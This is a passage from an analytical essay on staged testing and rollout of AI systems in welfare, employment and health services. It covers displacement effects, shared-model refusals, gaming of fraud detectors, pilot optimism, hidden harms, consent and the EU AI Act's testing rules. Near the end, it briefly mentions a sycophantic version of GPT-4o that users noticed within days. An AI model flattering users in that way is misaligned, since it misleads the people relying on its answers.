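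An organisation can guard against this by measuring staff's unaided performance before it introduces the system and every few months afterwards. It should also keep some staff who never use the system. In the welfare office, the four caseworkers who decide a random fifth of applications by hand are a fair comparison only if they don't spend the rest of the week approving the system's drafts.

### Competition for the same places

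When people compete for a limited number of jobs, school places or appointments, a system can help everyone who uses it in a pilot but hardly anyone once everybody has it.

The clearest demonstration involved human counsellors rather than AI. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a French programme that gave young graduates intensive help finding a job. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose who got the offer within each market.

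J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* gives the differences after eight months. The table applies them to a hypothetical baseline in which 20% of job seekers find long-term work where nobody gets help.

| | Offered help | Not offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with the programme | 20.4% | 17.9% |
| Areas without the programme | – | 20.0% |

An ordinary trial compares people in the same area, so it would have shown a gain of 2.5 percentage points. Most of that gap arose because people who were not offered help did worse than they would have done without the programme. Compared with people in areas where nobody got help, those offered it gained only 0.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In the most competitive job markets, people who were not offered help lost 7.7 points. After 12 months, even the advantage over others in the same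 area had disappeared.

The size of the loss is uncertain, though the need to check for harm to bystanders is clearer. In slides with the same title, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) reported an earlier analysis of employment at six months. The estimated loss for people without an offer was only 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.1, and there was a clear loss only among men.

A Danish experiment with automated advice found a different pattern. Everyone on unemployment benefit in Denmark has to visit the public job website at least once a week. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, randomly varied what the site showed to about 92,000 of them. Some saw how many vacancies there were in the occupations they had chosen, some saw other occupations that similar workers had moved into successfully, and some saw both. The share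 of people who got advice also varied by region.

Where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, either kind on its own raised recipients' earnings and working hours by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. Where more than three-quarters got it, recipients earned about as much as people without it. Records of job applications suggest that this happened because similar people got similar advice and applied for the same jobs. Unlike in France, people without advice did not lose out. *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, a later summary by the same researchers for IZA World of Labor, reports the same pattern but puts the gain at low coverage at "more than 5%", so its exact size is uncertain.

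This kind of failure is hard to foresee when a rollout expands in stages. A pilot that reached 10% of Danish job seekers would probably have shown a real gain, and so would the next stage at 30%. The gain would have vanished only near full coverage, after the earlier results had given the organisation good reason to think the question settled.

During the widening stage, an organisation should therefore randomly vary the share of people it serves from area to area, as the French and Danish researchers did. Some areas should reach full coverage early, and some should have no coverage. This requires many areas whose residents rarely compete with each other, so it suits a national agency better than a single charity.

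Developers can also change the system's objective. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, tested a French system that matches job seekers with firms to maximise total employment, instead of giving each person the best advice in isolation. Altmann and colleagues suggest limiting advice to the people it helps most. In their experiment, suggesting other occupations mainly helped people who were looking for work in occupations with poor prospects.

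### One model behind many refusals

When many institutions use the same model, each can make fewer mistakes while more people are wrongly refused by all of them. Suppose people in need can apply to three charities, each of which wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants. If the charities make their mistakes independently, all three will refuse one qualified applicant in 1,000 (0.1³). If all three then buy the same system, which wrongly refuses only 5%, each charity's own test will show that mistakes have halved, but all three will refuse the same 50 of every 1,000 qualified applicants. The real increase would be smaller, because separate caseworkers also tend to make mistakes on the same confusing applications.

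*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization. In related work, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a group of employers can make worse choices overall by adopting a shared algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use.

Bommasani and colleagues provide the first large-scale evidence from real use. Among people who applied for ten positions screened by pymetrics, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten. If rejections had been independent, each with the average probability of 41.8%, about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten, rather than one in 25. Some companies used exactly the same model. Pymetrics also stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in later applications.

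Part of the excess in rejections by every employer must reflect real differences between applicants, since a weak candidate would do badly even if employers decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues respond with data from an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, where rejections by every firm were about as common as independent decisions would produce. But researchers wrote those applications, and invented applicants probably differ from one another less than real ones. A stronger point is that if every applicant had applied for every position, at least one pymetrics model would have recommended each of them. By the models' criteria, then, even the people who were rejected everywhere they applied were suitable for at least one job.

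Raghavan has since become more sceptical about the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however the firms choose. Once the first firm has hired its top-ranked candidate, the candidate it ranked second can be the next firm's top choice.

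That argument is convincing when the number of jobs is fixed. It doesn't apply to welfare payments or prescriptions, because when an office wrongly refuses a family, nobody else receives the payment instead. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, candidates would have a better chance when firms used different algorithms. They set this case aside because it would mean that variety creates jobs. But welfare offices do work like those firms, since they are supposed to pay everyone who meets the conditions.

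Hedden and Raghavan also note that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. To find it, somebody has to see the results from all the institutions at once, because no charity can tell from its own records whether the others refused the same person. The supplier or a regulator would have to link the records and report how many people were refused by every institution. Until then, each institution could ask applicants whether another one has refused them, and have a person decide those cases without seeing the model's output.

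### People adapt to the system

Nobody has a reason to manipulate a system during a silent trial, and in a small pilot few people know how it works. After launch, people learn which details affect the system's output and change those details.

Suppose 80 of 1,000 applicants hide income, and a fraud detector flags 60 of them along with 40 honest people. Word then spreads that the detector looks for large cash deposits, and 30 of the 60 avoid being flagged by making smaller ones. The detector still flags the 40 honest people, who had no reason to change their deposits. The share of flags that are correct falls from 60% to 43%, so most of the people flagged are now honest.

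Floridi and colleagues repeat an example from Rayid Ghani about systems that predict which police officers will mistreat the public. If a system counts recent uses of force, an officer with two in the past 80 days could be careful for ten more days until the count returns to zero. The officer's score would then improve even if their habits had not changed. The example is hypothetical, but Floridi and colleagues also cite research on corporate fraud in which such adaptation did weaken predictions. It is much less clear how common this adaptation is in welfare or health services.

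Keeping the model secret would make it harder to manipulate, but it would prevent applicants from understanding and challenging decisions. It is better to rely on details that are hard to fake, such as wages reported by an employer, and to ask benefit advisers before launch how they would get round the system. After launch, staff should investigate a small random sample of cases, regardless of how the system scored them. If a growing share of the fraud they find is in cases the system cleared, people have probably learned to evade detection. This resembles drift, but the system itself has caused the change.

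Staff also adapt to the system. Caseworkers under pressure may discover that an application moves faster if they leave a certain box blank. The Norwegian doctors had to switch their AI tool on for each examination. Pedersen and colleagues report that some found its sound disturbing and that false alarms could be exhausting. Doctors who put up with this during a study may leave the tool off afterwards. The office should record when staff use the system and watch them work again several months after launch.

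### Pilots that look better than routine use

The sites that volunteer for a pilot usually have keen managers and good equipment. Developers visit often and fix problems quickly, and staff know they are being watched. The results may be accurate for the pilot site but too optimistic for sites that adopt the system later.

The evidence, again from colonoscopy, is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The gastroenterologist Muhammad Ali Butt says in *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) that most such trials took place at academic centres under fairly controlled conditions. Pedersen and colleagues found no benefit for experienced doctors, and they cite two studies of everyday practice that also found none.

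Their results suggest one reason a pilot might mislead. AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, so a teaching hospital full of trainees would benefit more than a clinic staffed by experienced doctors. A manager who knew only the hospital's average benefit could not predict the clinic's.

However, the benefit does not always shrink. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals. Detection was significantly better with AI, whatever the doctor's skill. The study included 269 doctors at hospitals with the devices, compared with 13 in the Norwegian study, so it is stronger evidence about routine use. Butt's own study of American health records also found more adenomas with AI and about half the rate of cancers between examinations, but it was a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker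 evidence.

The veterans' study also shows how to avoid the problem. The 42 hospitals with AI were chosen at random, so they included reluctant sites as well as keen ones. An organisation can also choose sites at random in its widening stage, and give each new site only as much training and technical support as it could provide to every site. If results hold up under those conditions, they will probably hold up at other sites.

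### Harms nobody chose to measure

Some harms don't appear in an organisation's records. Suppose 2,000 families a month apply for emergency payments and the system wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 40 families. Another 100 families who qualify stop applying because they are afraid a computer will accuse them of fraud. The system has then kept 140 families from their money, but only 40 appear in the office's figures. The drop in applications may even look like a success, because spending has fallen.

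Loss of explanation is also hard to see. A caseworker who refuses an application can tell the family that a payslip is missing and ask them to bring it tomorrow. If a system sends a correct refusal letter without a useful reason, the family may give up, even though the office has made no error by its own measure. People who receive several such letters may stop trusting the office and ignore later offers of help, even those unrelated to AI.

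There is little direct evidence of how often AI systems cause these harms, partly because researchers tend to study what is easy to count. Even in medicine, a study's main outcome can leave out a harm. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review of AI in bowel cancer prevention, AI leads doctors to remove about 11–39% more polyps that could not have become cancer. Each removal carries a small risk. A hospital that judged the system only by its adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one precancerous polyp of this type, would miss these extra removals.

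The welfare office can look for these harms. Before launch, it can ask applicants and their advisers what they fear losing, and treat the most serious answers as hypotheses to test. It may be able to estimate from tax records how many families qualify, and then track the share who apply. It can also phone 100 applicants it refused and ask whether they know why and what they could do next. Surveying families who qualify but have not applied is harder and more expensive, but no other method reaches them.

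A pilot is a good time to ask such questions because researchers can follow up on an unexpected complaint and add a measure for it to the later trial.

### What staging catches well

Staged testing is best at catching failures that are frequent, quick to appear, easy to see, and fall on the person whose case the system is handling. A fault that occurs in 5% of cases has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the first 60 cases. If the harm shows within days and staff can recognise it, they will probably find the fault while it has affected only a few people.

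Staged testing can catch many serious faults, including the Toronto kidney model's false alarms, the patrol route across water, Tessa's dieting advice and Robodebt's averaging. An organisation that skipped staging because some harms would still get through would expose far more people to faults like these.

The harms in this section lack at least one of those four properties, or appear only when conditions change after the test. The organisation can still detect most of them, but only if it plans for them before the relevant stage begins.

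| Type of harm | Stage that could reveal it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a small group | Supervised first use | About 300 reviewed cases from that group to rule out a rate above 1% |
| Loss of skill | Randomised trial, then monitoring | Unaided performance measured before launch and every few months afterwards |
| Competition for the same places | Widening | Many separate areas, with the share of people served varied at random from 0% to 100% |
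| The same person refused everywhere | Monitoring by the supplier or a regulator | Records linked across institutions |
| Gaming and workarounds | Monitoring | Random checks whatever the score, and observation of staff months after launch |
| Results that shrink after the pilot | Widening | Randomly chosen sites with only routine support |
| Fear, lost explanations and lost trust | Writing hypotheses, then the pilot | Interviews with applicants, and a survey of people who qualify but do not apply |

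## Harms and costs of the testing itself

Staged deployment limits how many people a faulty system can hurt, but the people in the first stage are still exposed to its faults. In a drug trial, an ethics committee approves the plan and patients normally give their consent. A welfare office may test a new way of deciding applications without either safeguard, and its applicants may never learn that they took part in a test. Testing also makes everyone outside the test wait for a system that might have helped them.

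### Conditions for an experiment on the public

The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. By this definition, introducing it is an experiment on society, even if the organisers don't call it one. To work out when such experiments are acceptable, he analysed three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule. He grouped their rules under four principles of medical ethics and adapted the rules to technology, producing 16 conditions.

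| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits remains<br>2. Somebody monitors the effects and respects privacy<br>3. The organisers can change or stop the experiment, and are willing to<br>4. They contain risks as far as is reasonable<br>5. They widen use deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more<br>6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in<br>7. The experiment does not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises |
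| Doing good | 8. Social benefits are reasonable to expect<br>9. It is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. The people affected know about it<br>11. A democratically legitimate body approves it<br>12. The people affected can influence it<br>13. They can withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit in particular<br>15. Risks and benefits are fairly shared<br>16. Harm is reversible, or the people harmed get compensation |

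The stages of a careful rollout mostly help to meet the conditions on avoiding harm. For example, a silent trial helps to meet the first of these conditions, and a stopping rule helps to meet the third. But an organisation could complete every stage and still violate all the conditions on autonomy and justice.

Van de Poel requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody knows the risks of a new technology well enough to weigh them precisely. This standard makes sense for the first few users. After a randomised trial, an organisation has better figures and should use them to weigh the risks against the benefits.

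He intends each condition to hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, so the conditions are not a checklist. An organisation that wants to go ahead can usually think of such a reason, so somebody with no stake in the project should judge whether the reason is good enough.

### Consent when people cannot go elsewhere

Van de Poel doubts that individual consent, the usual protection in medicine, can work for technology in general. Organisers often cannot identify everyone who will be affected. Even if they could, one person could veto something that would help thousands. And nobody can properly inform people about risks that are still unknown. The French job-seekers who lost out because others got counselling illustrate the first problem, since they had no part in the programme to consent to. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with public information and democratic approval.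 The rights to influence the experiment and to leave it, and the conditions on justice, are meant to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people.

A welfare office knows who its applicants are, so it could ask each of them for consent, but they may not be free to refuse. If a mother who has run out of money can get a decision from the AI system in two days or from a caseworker in six weeks, she will probably choose the system, but her signature is weak evidence that she accepts the risk. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet make this point about automated welfare in general in *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. They write that claimants have "no option but to consent" to more surveillance if they want essential services.

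Patients in Utah's prescription pilot have more choice, because they can ask their own doctor for a renewal. But Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, notes that the pilot is meant to help people who struggle to see a clinician, and they may not have that option in practice.

Consent means more if people lose nothing by refusing. The office could promise people who decline that a caseworker will decide within the same two days, and have someone other than the deciding official ask for consent. It could also let applicants switch to a caseworker after they have seen the system's decision. Because most who switched would be people the system had turned down, researchers would have to record its original decisions and keep these people in the results so that its mistakes don't disappear from the data.

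Asking for consent also changes who takes part. Suppose 5% of applicants need an interpreter, and 20% of them agree to the test, compared with 80% of everyone else. They would make up about 1.3% of participants (0.01/0.77), so a test with 1,000 people would include 13 of them instead of 50. The office would learn least about a group it has particular reason to worry about. It should translate the forms and recruit from this group for longer. Dropping the consent requirement would give better data, but it would mean testing the system without consent on the people the data are supposed to protect.

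### Who goes first, and who repairs the damage

Organisations may be tempted to test on people who are unlikely to complain. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet discuss "ethics dumping", the practice of moving ethically doubtful research to places with weaker protection. They cite the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which used its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, both countries with weaker data protection laws.

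Testing in a poorer country isn't always exploitation. The trial of AI Consult took place in Nairobi clinics whose own patients stood to benefit from the tool, and Kenyan doctors judged the results. The trial would have been much harder to defend if the clinics had never been likely to use the tool.

Leaving vulnerable people out of a test to protect them is a mistake, because they then get the system later without any evidence that it is safe for them. In an office that makes emergency payments, nearly every applicant is vulnerable, so excluding them would leave almost no one in the test. It is usually better to add protections, such as having a caseworker check every decision about people who need an interpreter. With those protections in place, a random draw is a fair way to choose who goes first, and it gives researchers a comparison group.

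Before a pilot starts, the office should set money aside to compensate families who are wrongly refused. Suppose the pilot covers 2,000 applications and the system might wrongly refuse up to 3% of them, or 60 families. If the office owes each family €800 and each has run up €200 in late fees, it needs €60,000. Many people never appeal, so to find these families, reviewers would have to recheck every refusal in the pilot.

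The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the greater and more permanent the harm from a wrong answer would be, the less willing it is to test a use. This is a sensible rule for choosing what to pilot, because money cannot undo an eviction or kidney damage, and compensating people is a poor substitute for being able to reverse the decision.

### What the law requires

American states and the European Union both let companies test AI under relaxed rules, but they protect participants in different ways.

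| | Utah agreement | EU sandbox | EU real-world test outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The state's AI office and the agency that regulates the field | A national authority | The market surveillance authority; 30 days' silence usually counts as approval |
| Duration | 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions | Depends on the project | 6 months, with one extension of up to 6 months |
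| Consent | Companies must make disclosures to consumers; the office's FAQ gives no general consent rule | The authority agrees safeguards with the company | Every participant, except in some law-enforcement tests |
| Undoing effects | Patients keep their usual legal remedies | Part of the agreed safeguards | Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the output |
| Liability | The company, which must have insurance or insure itself | The company, though it escapes fines under the Act if it follows the plan and official guidance in good faith | The company |
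| Status in December 2026 | In use | Countries have until August 2027 to open one | Rules apply since August 2026 |

A Utah agreement sets aside or adjusts only the rules it names. For Doctronic, the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct as long as the company follows the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). All other law still applies, and patients can still sue. Utah also publishes the agreements, so patients can read the terms. In the EU, the public cannot see the registration of a real-world test unless the provider agrees.

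The EU's rules for tests outside a sandbox are stricter about consent. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61* (2024), participants must freely consent before the test, after being told its purpose, its duration, any inconvenience, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed. They can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. *Article 60* makes an exception for law enforcement if asking for consent would prevent the test. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the organisers must delete their personal data afterwards.

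A city testing a welfare fraud detector would probably not qualify for this exception, because checking benefit claims is usually an administrative task. It would have to ask applicants for permission, and those hiding income could decline. The city could still learn how often the detector wrongly flags honest applicants, which matters most to them, but not how much fraud it finds.

In a sandbox, the authority and the company agree on the safeguards for tests with real people. Developers can also reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only under certain conditions. One condition, which WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) calls particularly challenging, is that the processing may not lead to decisions that affect the people in the data. Developers can therefore use such data only for something like a replay of past records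 or a silent trial.

The consent rule has a large gap because Article 60 covers only tests that take place before a company puts a system on the market or into service. If a city buys a finished system and extends it from one office to ten, the Act treats this as ordinary use. A rollout to 200,000 applicants therefore requires no consent, even if it is the first time anyone measures what happens to them, while a pre-market test on 200 applicants can require consent from each one.

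Another gap arises because the real-world testing rules apply before the main rules for high-risk uses such as welfare. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* records that the testing rules became applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for each country to have a sandbox and 2 December 2027 as the start of the main high-risk rules. Until December 2027, a company can probably put a welfare system straight into service without meeting those main rules, so it has little reason to choose a formal test that requires consent. Data protection law still applies.

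### Whether state sandboxes produce useful evidence

An experiment from which no one can learn anything exposes people to risk for no purpose. Van de Poel quotes medical ethicists who call valid science "a fundamental ethical requirement", and the same standard should apply to sandboxes.

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy. He discussed state sandboxes in a December 2026 interview with Hughes (2026), *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*. A month earlier, he asked a conference whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80%, or 70%. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said, as Tanner reports.

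A sandbox can't answer that question with accuracy figures alone, because the answer also depends on how well clinicians do without the algorithm, what happens to patients after each kind of mistake, and how many extra false alarms a hospital would accept to catch one more case. A sandbox can measure the first two if it includes a comparison group. Utah's early results mainly show how often physicians agreed with the AI and don't measure either.

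Earlier sandboxes have had discouraging results. The National Taxpayers Union describes American federal programmes for financial products that mostly gave individual companies assurances instead of producing evidence for new rules. ITIF's *States Should Move AI Pilot Programs From Siloed Tests to Statewide Deployment* warns that states without clear measures may repeat experiments and never use the results. Anderson's organisation proposed a national network of laboratories to test medical AI in 2023 but later scrapped the plan, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

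States could learn much more from their pilots by agreeing on what to measure. Suppose six states each observe 5,000 AI renewals and find no harm. By the rule of three, each state can rule out a harm rate above 6 in 10,000. Together they have 30,000 cases and can rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. But they can only combine their cases if they test the same version of the AI on similar drugs and define harm in the same way. That will take coordination, since states are writing their own rules. Tanner reports that 22 states passed 33 laws on AI in health care in the first seven months of 2026.

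### The cost of waiting

Supporters of faster deployment argue that delay also hurts people. In their view, a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills while a regulator deliberates is no better off than one who gets the wrong pills from an AI system. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that "avoiding AI is not the same as making it safe." Zachary Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he wanted innovators to be able to proceed without "waiting years and years" for the government.

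The argument is right that an organisation should count both kinds of harm, and a simple calculation shows that testing first can lead to more harm than launching immediately. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being bad. If everyone had it, a good system would prevent 200 serious harms a year, and a bad one would cause 600 extra harms a year. The agency can launch it for everyone or test it first. Suppose also that harms appear immediately and that a test always gives the right answer, after which everyone gets the system only if it is good.

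| | Launch for everyone, fault found after 1 year | Launch for everyone, fault found after 3 years | Test on 5% for 1 year | Test on 50% for 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If good: harms prevented in the first year | 200 | 200 | 10 | 181 |
| If bad: extra harms before it stops | 600 | 1,800 | 30 | 57 |
| Expected result | 40 prevented | 200 caused | 2 prevented | 133 prevented |

The expected result in the first column is 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 600 = 40. From the second year on, a good system helps everyone under all four plans, so those later benefits don't affect the comparison between plans.

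If the agency would find a fault within a year anyway, launching at once prevents 38 more harms than a year-long test on 5% of people, so the objection is correct in that case. But if a fault would go unnoticed for three years, launching at once causes 200 harms on average, and the small test is much better. Three years is plausible, since Robodebt ran for about four, although critics had identified its fault much earlier. By contrast, users noticed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. The case for launching quickly is therefore strongest when mistakes are obvious and easy to repair.

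The short test on half the population beats the other three plans. The precision of a comparison depends on the share of people with the system multiplied by the share without it, which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the test on 5% of the population and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the test on half. The larger test therefore gathers information about five times as fast and matches a year of the smaller test in ten weeks, so a good system reaches everyone almost ten months sooner.

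If the system is bad, the large test harms 57 people instead of 30, so someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it may prefer the small test. The large test also loses much of its advantage if harms take months to surface. An agency should expose half the population only after a silent trial and supervised use have ruled out the worst faults.

Real tests can also give wrong results. If a test wrongly rejects one good system in five, an expected 0.8 × 0.2 × 200 = 32 harms a year go unprevented for as long as the rejection stands. An agency that rejects a system because the results were inconclusive should therefore consider running a larger test. It should also set a deadline for deciding what to do with a system that passes, because waiting six months for a committee meeting delays a useful system's benefits as much as six more months of testing would.

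### Systems that nobody should pilot

Other critics think staged testing is too permissive. Once a city has a pilot, the discussion turns to error rates and thresholds, and people who object to the whole idea are asked which variables to remove. Every gate then tests only whether the system works, without considering whether the city should have it. This happened to Amsterdam's welfare recipients with Smart Check.

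A phrase like "social good" can make this worse by presenting a political choice as a shared aim. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet find most definitions of AI for social good "broad, aspirational, and hollow", including an earlier one by Floridi and colleagues. They argue that a government can describe almost any digital welfare project in those terms, while claimants get more surveillance, less contact with caseworkers and more difficulty overturning mistakes. They also note that such projects have coincided with cuts to welfare budgets. An accuracy test would not identify any of these problems.

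*On the Limits of Design* (Mökander, 2021) gives two reasons why good design cannot settle such disputes. The first is that people disagree about what kind of society they want, so designers have no agreed blueprint, and words like "fairness" hide the disagreement. Amsterdam, for example, had to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. The second comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that societies are largely spontaneous orders that grow out of the actions of many people, each with knowledge that no central planner has. Even well-meant interventions therefore have effects nobody can predict.

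These two reasons have different implications for staging. If nobody can predict a system's effects, it makes sense to try it on a small scale and watch closely. Mökander still considers design useful as long as it leaves room for society and technology to adapt to each other, and Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet also want projects to start small and local. But starting small does not resolve a disagreement about aims. A pilot can show that a fraud detector finds 50 more cases a year and leads to 200 needless investigations, but whether that trade-off is fair remains a political question.

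Defenders of pilots can reply that refusing to test is a political choice too, because it keeps the existing process, which may be slow or biased. They can add that people argue better when they have facts, and that Amsterdam ended its project partly because of what the pilot found. These are good replies to critics who expect a system to work badly, but they don't address the objections of people who would oppose it even if it worked perfectly.

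Van de Poel's condition of democratic approval lets people raise such objections outside the tests, and the EU has already ruled out some tests. Article 60 does not lift the Act's bans, so nobody may run a real-world test of a prohibited practice, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have also covered AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent.

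Approval should also be limited to a stated purpose. A council might approve a system that searches tax records for families who are missing out on benefits. The same software could later be used to look for families who receive too much. The accuracy tests might carry over with few changes, but the purpose would be quite different from the one approved, so the council should have to vote again.
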